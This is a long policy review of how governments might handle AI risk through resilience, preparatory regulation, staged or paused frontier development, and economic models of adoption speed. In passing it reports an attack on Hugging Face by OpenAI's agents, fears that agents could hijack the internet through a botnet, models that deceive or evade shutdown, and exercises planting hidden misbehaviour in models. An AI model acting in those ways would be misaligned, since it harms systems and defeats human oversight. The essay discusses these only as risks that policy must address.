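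They say governments neglect resilience because it needs new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, and American government has become slow at all of these. By contrast, a president can act alone against a handful of AI companies, and burdening the firms that created the risk feels fair. This is a serious difficulty for their recommendation, which depends on abilities they think the government lacks. They answer that the country will need those abilities for every later technology too, so it may as well start building them now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit laboratory to study the problem. Nineteen months after the original essay, they still described resilience as the most neglected part of managing AI risks and said it "must become central".

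### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to turn "resilience" into a list of tasks. They distinguish *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability once people have it, from changes to AI systems or to who can use them. Climate policy makes the same distinction between preparing for a hotter world and cutting emissions, and the OECD estimated that 27% of climate finance went to preparation.

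In their scheme, harm from AI comes about in five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the last three stages. Society can *avoid* the dangerous use, *defend* against the initial harm or *remedy* its consequences.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, tailoring each one to its recipient. The initial harm occurs when an employee is deceived and gives the criminal access to the company's files. The wider damage follows when the criminal sells weapon designs to a hostile state.

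To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter attackers. The company can defend itself by training staff, installing software that flags suspicious messages and requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. To limit the damage from a successful theft, it can keep some false documents among the real ones. The government can also discourage former employees from working for the hostile state, because designs are often hard to use without people who know what the documents leave out.

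These measures work whichever model the criminal uses, and most would also stop a criminal who doesn't use AI. A filter on one company's model affects only the people using that model, and it can block legitimate work. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge of viruses from a model, which might hinder a terrorist but also hinders students and scientists who fight disease.

Several weak protections can add up to a strong one. If each of the three layers stops seven attacks in ten, and they fail independently, only about 27 attacks in a thousand do their full damage. In practice the layers won't be independent, because a model that writes a convincing email may also be good at spotting the false documents. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people think of measures, which then need trials and cost estimates. They don't claim that any particular measure works.

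Bernardi and colleagues describe how a society adapts by repeating three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure the results. Societies have often been slow at this. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some damage from AI could become permanent before a society completes the first cycle. For example, mass unemployment might cause unrest that is much harder to deal with than the early job losses would have been.

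### Paying for defences that markets neglect

Fist and colleagues argue that companies underfund defences such as systems that detect new diseases early, because they can't sell the benefit. Everyone would benefit from such a system, but few would pay for it. An arms manufacturer therefore has little reason to fund one, though it has good reason to train its own staff. AI developers have some incentive to prevent misuse, but they would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe.

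Fist and colleagues also think the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones do. Many AI capabilities can be used for attack or defence. A system with knowledge of viruses could help somebody design one or help a health agency monitor for one, and a tool that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first. Progress is fastest where data is plentiful and there is little need for slow physical experiments, so a government that pays for the right data or research can get a defence developed sooner. One proposal in their collection is for the US Department of Defense to run large exercises in which one team plants hidden misbehaviour in AI models and another tries to find it.

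The most encouraging precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The government gave manufacturers incentives, coordinated its agencies and sped up regulation. The country reportedly had a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. But scientists already knew which virus they were fighting, and a clinical trial could show whether a vaccine worked. Governments defending against AI misuse have to choose which attacks to prepare for before they happen, and they may choose badly. Nine months is also longer than Kapoor and Narayanan think it takes for models that anybody can download to catch up with the best ones.

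Jackson gives governments a more self-interested reason to pay for defences. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, however good the safety devices. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing their agents. Suppose one country earns 100 units from AI and loses 60 to accidents and attacks, while a slower adopter earns 80 and loses 20. The slower adopter gains more overall, 60 units to 40. Both this example and Jackson's own scenarios are hypothetical, but they show how spending on defence could help a country compete.

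### When the threat arrives before the defence

Fist and colleagues acknowledge that no "iron law" makes defensive capabilities grow as fast as offensive ones. That supports public funding, but it also means the funding may come too late. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but a small hospital may run old equipment that nobody maintains. Kapoor and Narayanan count hospitals, schools and power grids among the places at real risk.

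Supporters of this approach want to give defenders a head start. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives a new model to a limited group. If defenders have it before attackers have anything as good, they can find and fix flaws first. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who leads public policy at the American funder Coefficient Giving, proposes an observatory that would use very large amounts of computing power to discover how dangerous the strongest models can be under controlled conditions. Watney hopes this would give society more time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that tests before release can help defenders, and they consider a voluntary testing arrangement a mild measure.

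All of these replies give defenders access to a model, or knowledge about it, before everyone else. Staged release does this by withholding the model from the public, so the middle position relies on short restrictions even though its supporters don't trust lasting ones. Nonproliferation can delay the spread of a model by months. That delay helps a good deal if defenders use it, but a hospital that can't afford to repair its systems would gain very little from it.

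Biological attacks leave more room for defence outside the model because an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting the steps themselves. Restricting access to materials and equipment seems more promising than restricting access to text.

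This position is least useful if AI capabilities jump suddenly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that this will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do. If that is right, nobody can prepare a defence against each new capability in turn. Competent public bodies would still be useful, since they might notice the jump early and have the authority to respond.

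### Preparing to regulate before deciding whether to

Winter and Bullock call their strategy *radical optionality*. Governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while they build the ability to regulate it well, in case they have to. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI and Bullock is a researcher there. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
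- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring or how best to handle them.
- A technology of such importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The necessary institutions take years to build, so a country can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth claim, that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. The published argument doesn't depend on it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

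Winter and Bullock use the example of nuclear weapons to argue to libertarians that oversight is needed. People can think that governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear bombs. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, some government will regulate it, and an unprepared one will probably do it badly. Winter and Bullock also argue against imposing strict rules now, because governments predict technology poorly and rules are hard to change. For example, a 1992 American law on home music recording was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because people began using personal computers instead.

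Most of their measures give officials better information. *Transparency* rules make companies publish some facts, so that academics and campaigners can study them. *Reporting* rules make companies give more sensitive facts privately to a government agency. Once both exist, independent auditors can check whether a company has adequate safety policies and follows them. Winter and Bullock also want protection for employees who warn the government about a danger even when nobody has broken a law. They note that a company could probably have released a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without breaking any law. California's law protects only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, and a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would go further.

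Governments also need people. Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They want the government to write security standards for AI companies and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts, because a government can't control a model that a foreign power has already stolen. They also want channels for sharing information between agencies and with allies, public testing of models, and definitions that regulators can update. They oppose national laws that override state AI laws before national rules exist to replace them, since Congress rarely passes laws and might leave the gap open for years.

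Watney adds that the chance to act may come suddenly. Congress reorganised domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and two other major programmes within a year. Politicians tend to use whatever plans already exist in such moments, so he wants good ones prepared in advance. He also gives a reason not to write today's technical beliefs into law. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally favoured including their own research in the text that models learn from. Many now think this is a mistake, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards that the research describes.

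The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. Even if a given measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money, they argue, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify it many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour similar policies, reject this style of reasoning because, like Castro, they see no solid basis for the probabilities. The same calculation might also justify stopping AI development, which Winter and Bullock don't want, if stopping had a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. They reply that stopping could forgo benefits just as large, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their case for almost unlimited spending therefore depends on preparation having no downside except the money spent.

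They don't say when a government should use the powers it has prepared. Regulation should come if it "becomes clear" that it is needed, but in September 2026 people disagreed about whether it was. The heads of leading laboratories wanted a slowdown, and Castro argued against one. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs, but legislators would still have to agree on the event in advance. If they couldn't, they might prepare indefinitely.

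### Who controls the new powers

A government that can regulate AI well can also misuse that ability. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They point to a 2026 contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for a lawful negotiating position. Yet a government might need those same powers in a real emergency, including the power to shut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model.

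As safeguards, they propose oversight by elected politicians and a requirement that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that expertise in testing models is harder to turn against citizens than a power to command companies. That seems right, but they name the White House as one of the overseers, and it offers little protection when the executive itself is misusing its powers. Congress and the courts would then have to provide most of the oversight. In a shorter defence of the strategy, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers.

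Companies could also capture the regulators. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and Watney wants engineers to move between those companies and public service. An official who hopes to return to a company may be reluctant to offend it. Watney proposes that several kinds of institution check one another, including independent auditors, a Congress with more technical staff, and a body that investigates AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. These checks would be weaker if all the institutions recruited from the same three or four companies. Barring officials from returning to industry for some years would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also make hiring harder.

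### Governments that use AI themselves

Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the case for public capacity by arguing that governments can't oversee AI well unless they also use it. For example, an agency might receive thousands of accident reports a week from companies whose staff work with AI. If its officials read each report by hand, they will fall behind, and if they have never used an AI agent, they may have to accept the companies' explanation of what went wrong. Mittelsteadt also thinks officials learn what AI can do by using it, but Forethought is concerned with whether the state can keep up with those it governs.

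Forethought also warns against adopting AI in haste. An agency that ignores AI until a crisis may have to rush, buying whatever one supplier offers without time to check its security or train staff to notice its errors. Starting slowly with low-risk tasks, such as sorting documents, would give officials experience before they rely on AI for anything important. Watney also sees a political risk, since one major scandal over government use of AI could set back the whole effort for years.

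Some people will object that government adoption of AI worsens the race between countries. Governments become large customers of the leading laboratories, whose sales pay for the next models, and armies and intelligence agencies may hurry because they expect their rivals to. Supporters of public defences sometimes encourage this thinking. Fist and colleagues say there is "no realistic plan B" if the United States loses its lead to China. But an agency can buy a document-sorting tool without joining a military race, and an older model will often do. Officials who oversee the newest models, however, need access to models of similar capability.

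Jackson's partial reply is that if careful countries accumulate more net benefit over time, a government does not need to adopt a risky system before a rival does. This argument would slow the race only if leaders believed it, and they might not when the system is a weapon.

### How small the burden is

Winter and Bullock's best evidence that preparation places little burden on developers is a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. About five companies would have had to email the bureau once every few months with information such as their safety test results. None of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often.

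Other measures are more burdensome. Audits take more work than emails, published information can reveal trade secrets, and some dismissed employees will bring weak whistleblower lawsuits. Reporting duties may also grow. The authors warn that regulation is hard to undo, and this applies to small rules as well as large ones. They reply that good drafting and oversight by elected politicians can keep the duties light, though they admit this won't necessarily be easy.

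The larger costs probably fall on people outside the AI industry. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. That may be true, but somebody has to repair the hospital's computers, screen the DNA orders and pay for backup power. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media sites could ask users to prove they are human, and that a person should approve certain high-stakes decisions. These measures take time and could slow adoption of useful tools. Jackson would answer that a hospital that spends money on protection loses less when an attack comes. A small hospital may still not have the money this year. Whether it has to delay its note-taking tool to pay for protection depends largely on whether the government funds the work or only requires it.

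## The case for slowing the most advanced development

People who want to slow the most advanced AI development fear that laboratories will soon improve their models faster than hospitals can install better defences or testers and governments can prepare. They make three different proposals, which commentators often treat as one.

*Staging* lets AI laboratories go on building stronger models if each one meets some condition before the next step, much as a regulator makes a new airliner pass tests before it carries passengers. A *pause* stops a kind of work for everybody until something specific has happened, such as the opening of a new regulator. Aviation regulators do this when they ground every aircraft of one type after a crash until engineers find the cause. A *ban* makes a kind of system illegal, just as a law can forbid supersonic passenger flights over land.

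### Why more time might help

All three proposals start from a worry about *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Methods for checking models may not keep up. A Google DeepMind researcher observed in July that testers can tell whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Some harm may also be irreversible, a possibility that matters in economic models of how fast to adopt AI too.

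Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one person's judgement, and people disagree about the speed of progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI development. AI agents also help safety researchers, so safety checks may get faster too.

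Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Now they have plenty, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on how much time a slowdown gains and whether laboratories use it well.

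### Staging

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, so people could sign without thinking a slowdown was necessary yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed on those grounds. The signatories named no event that should trigger a slowdown, and all work could continue in the meantime. Their request resembles Winter and Bullock's radical optionality. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found it too soft. He said experts disagree about whether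 AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the best-known researchers signed, but the letter is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

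A month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a more definite plan, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Until then he had mostly supported transparency laws, such as California's, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws persuaded him that it was time for binding rules.

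A test before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face attack did. Amodei's next plan also covers what happens there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, lists five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks every time it started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and it would disclose serious incidents.
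- Government testers or licensed private ones would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with the access of an employee.
- A company would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security hadn't improved to match.

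The newest of these ideas is a waiting period before a laboratory can use a new model to build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human understanding the process, but he doesn't want to forbid ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data. During the wait, the laboratory could continue research with its older models. It could also sell the new model, for example to a hospital for drafting notes, if the model had passed its tests.

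Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI research might accelerate. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, well below the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The delay was short because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one. This result comes from a single simulation of something that has never happened, and it covers only the waiting period. Blocking a training run until safety improves could cause a much longer delay.

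Anthropic has adopted a milder version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, this restriction causes a 37-day delay. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and started moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls the steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

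Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants Anthropic to stop the car. He calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would give humanity 84 extra days, even if nobody made any progress during the waits.

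Other companies have also proposed advancing AI in stages. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. The companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law by early December.

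American officials have nevertheless used existing powers to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted who could use it after officials found similar capabilities in it. So the United States already has a kind of staging, but without the published tests and limits on official discretion that Amodei wants.

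### Pausing and banning

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that combines all three approaches. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced AI development would pause when the law passed, without any test result or accident to trigger it. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That stage resembles Amodei's June proposal.

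The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill covers two kinds of system:

- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

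Both definitions would be hard to apply. No one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The first definition is also very broad, because it includes AI that only equals people. When he signed the July letter, Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that laboratories were very close to AI that can exceed even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If he is right, the ban might soon cover ordinary commercial products, perhaps including the model behind a hospital's note-taking tool. A narrower ban on systems that resist shutdown or build their own successors would be less likely to cover such products, though lawmakers would still need a test for each trait.

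Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. Support for a ban predates the alarm of 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2025 that over 50,000 people had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The ban could end once scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public supported it, which makes it closer to a very long pause.

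Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since done well in the midterm elections, but President Trump opposes even much milder oversight and could veto the bill.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies can't build AI safely. Häggström and others want companies to stop at once, whatever their competitors do.

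### What could keep spreading

Most of these measures would leave existing AI tools alone. Even a pause on training wouldn't require anyone to stop using current models, and it might free some of the laboratories' computers to run them for more customers.

Amodei would speed up some uses of AI while slowing development of the most advanced systems. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs and worries that regulators will hold them up. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He wants agencies to set standards now that AI simulations must meet before they can replace some animal tests and parts of clinical trials.

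Amodei's drug proposal also helps answer the objection that slowing AI would lead to deaths. He takes this objection seriously because his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if better rules cut even one year from drug approval, many patients would gain more than they lost from a four-month delay in AI progress. Faster approval wouldn't help people whose treatment depends on a discovery that only a stronger model can make. It also doesn't address Castro's point that defenders need strong models to find flaws in software. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets its own security staff use a new model immediately, but a hospital would still have to wait if a regulator blocked the model's release.

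Staging can also interrupt tools that people already depend on. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers lost access for weeks. A government that wants AI in hospitals would need to plan for such interruptions, for example by making sure hospitals can switch to an older model.

### Rivals and inspectors

AI laboratories face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all of them slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among the laboratories that a slowdown may be necessary but that none can risk going first. A law that applied to all American laboratories would solve this problem within the United States.

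Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese laboratories didn't slow down, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on advanced chips to extend the lead, while seeking an agreement with China on safety. These aims are in tension, since the United States would be asking for cooperation from a government whose AI industry it was trying to hold back. The White House has made a little progress by setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Sanders and Casar also want both international agreements and export controls.

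An agreement does little if nobody can check compliance. Amodei relies on outside evaluators to do this within a company, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could read internal records to see who had used a new model and for what. But they would also have to decide what counted as capability research, and much research improves both safety and capability. A better method for making a model follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and also more useful to customers. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Such supervisors were inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so access doesn't guarantee that they will notice a problem or act on it.

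To verify each other's compliance, countries could have inspectors try to locate large collections of AI chips and monitor their use, since frontier training needs many chips. That might reveal a large training run, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a 60-day wait, because using a model to help with research may leave few signs outside the building.

### Who would gain from the rules

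David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. He argues that risk assessments and audits cost about the same for large and small companies, so a big laboratory with one family of models can afford them but a startup can't. He adds that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are now making.

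Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt a business that adapts a small model to process its invoices. They would cover a startup trying to catch up with Anthropic, which would face the new costs just as it became a serious competitor. Such a startup would already be spending heavily on computing power, so the tests might add little to its bill. But as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards.

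Anthropic's change of position on state laws is some evidence against regulatory capture. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law that would override state laws on the safety matters it covered, which would have spared the company from following several sets of rules. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. A company that wanted convenient rules would have had reason to keep the earlier position.

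Some critics favour regulation but want someone other than the AI companies to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks, by contrast, would respond to the risk of regulatory capture with fewer rules.

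Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The company went public on 19 November and announced its 14-day wait eleven days later. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading. A slowdown can benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. On the other side, Jensen Huang, who opposed the September call, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips laboratories use for training, and Sacks made his career investing in technology startups.

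This is a reason to keep the companies from choosing the thresholds or paying the testers directly. It doesn't show that anybody is insincere, and Anthropic does give up something when it postpones a model it could sell. If the government paid for the tests, Sacks's objection about startups would also be much weaker.

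## How fast to adopt a technology that may do harm

How much caution is worthwhile depends largely on whether people will notice harm early and can undo it. A hospital that finds mistakes in its AI note-taking tool can go back to typing notes next week, but going back may take years if a whole generation of its doctors has never written a note unaided. Economists have modeled how such differences affect the best speed of adoption. Their models show which facts the answer depends on, but governments can't use them to find out how dangerous AI is.

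### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, such as health care, schools and banking. Every sector starts with an old technology, and a planner who cares about everybody's welfare decides when each one should switch to a new technology. The decision depends mainly on four things:

- How fast the new technology improves. Its output always grows faster than the old technology's.
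- How likely it is to be dangerous, a belief with the symbol μ. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster arrives at an unknown date, with a chance λ in any given year.
- How much damage a sector suffers each year after the disaster if it still uses the technology. The damage grows with the technology's quality, since an AI model that writes better also writes better disinformation.
- How likely a sector is to be stuck. With probability η, a sector that is using the technology when the disaster strikes can't switch back.

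People learn about the danger simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, however many sectors use it. In any year, the planner lets a sector use the new technology if

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (what the sector loses if it is stuck).

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms too. If the technology is dangerous, this becomes known after 20 years on average, so λ is 5% a year, and half the sectors using it would be unable to stop. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4%.

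In the least dangerous sector, the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1% (20% of 5%), and the chance that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck is half that, 0.5%. A stuck sector permanently loses what it could have produced with the old technology, because the damage cancels everything the new one produces. At 2% growth and 4% discounting, that loss equals 50 years of output, so a 0.5% chance of it is an expected loss of a quarter of a year's output. Even this sector should therefore use the new technology in the first year only if it produces at least 25% more than the old one.

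In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, so nobody should adopt the new one at first. The gain from switching then grows while μ falls, to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The safest sectors switch first and more dangerous ones follow. Adoption then speeds up, because each halving of μ roughly doubles the damage the planner can risk. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, every sector has adopted it after about 40 years.

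If the technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption for two reasons. First, the damage to a sector that is stuck grows along with the technology. A loss that grows by 2.6% a year, discounted at 4%, is worth about 71 times its first year's value, but at 3.8% growth it is worth 500 times. Second, delay matters less when growth is fast, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future and waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of it. Even so, with these numbers the formula has the first sector adopting the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, and adoption of the faster technology falls behind only after about year 22.

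The factor of 500 depends on the damage growing forever. If engineers or legislators could end it after 20 years, the two factors would be about 17 and 20, and faster growth would hardly increase the danger. So the result holds only if people never learn to repair the harm, which is a stricter condition than the harm being hard to reverse.

The case for slower adoption also depends on the damage being large. When a sector's damage is smaller than what it produces with the new technology, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption. A hospital's note-taking tool probably fits this case, since the hospital can still treat patients when some notes are wrong. But they add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer wait, even if the average damage is small.

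Private firms adopt sooner than the planner would, because they consider only the damage they bear themselves. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax on all use of the technology would slow adoption everywhere but leave the order unchanged. To change the order, the government would need a separate tax for each sector or a temporary ban on use in the most dangerous ones.

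Nobody has measured μ, λ or η for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman say such values are hugely uncertain. The immediate gain is easier to observe and matters a lot. If AI tools already perform 25% better than what they replace, the safest sectors should adopt them now, even on these rather pessimistic numbers.

### Learning by use

This model assumes that people learn just as much about the danger if nobody uses the technology. That is reasonable for some harms. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on anyone adopting the technology, and people learned a good deal from it. But the assumption fits poorly for others, such as those from Epic's sepsis tool, which looked accurate in internal tests. Its faults became visible only once hospitals had used it.

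Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a case where society learns whether AI is harmful by using it. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share that has adopted. The planner therefore learns for certain whether AI is harmful if the whole economy adopts it, and learns nothing if no one does.

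Suppose full use yields 10 per period, harmful AI does damage of 30 per period, and the planner cares equally about both periods. With a 40% chance of harm, full use loses 2 on average in the first period (10 minus 40% of 30), so a planner who couldn't learn from using AI would never adopt it. But adopting everywhere shows the planner whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and yields 10 in the second period, and otherwise the planner switches it off. The second period is therefore worth 6 on average, and the whole plan is worth 4.

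Learning by use thus justifies adopting a more suspect technology. Without it, the planner in this example adopts only if the chance of harm is below a third, and with it the limit rises to a half. In general, with benefit b, damage d and a weight δ on the second period, the planner should adopt if μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

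All this assumes the planner can switch AI off. If adoption is irreversible, learning helps only the part of the economy that hasn't adopted yet. When a share x of the economy adopts in the first period, the chance of seeing the harm rises with x, while the share the planner can still protect, 1 − x, falls. In Gans's equations the value of learning is proportional to x(1 − x), which is zero if nobody or everybody adopts and highest if half the economy does.

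When learning is possible, partial adoption can be best for both optimists and mild pessimists. With the same benefit and damage, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 25% should adopt the technology in 75% of the economy, but would adopt it everywhere if learning were impossible. A planner who puts the chance at 35% should adopt it in a little under half the economy, rather than nowhere. Above about 38%, the planner should not adopt it at all.

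Gans calls learning that doesn't depend on using the technology "lab learning". He compares adoption in the first period with what the planner would choose if no learning were possible. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt even then.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
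| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

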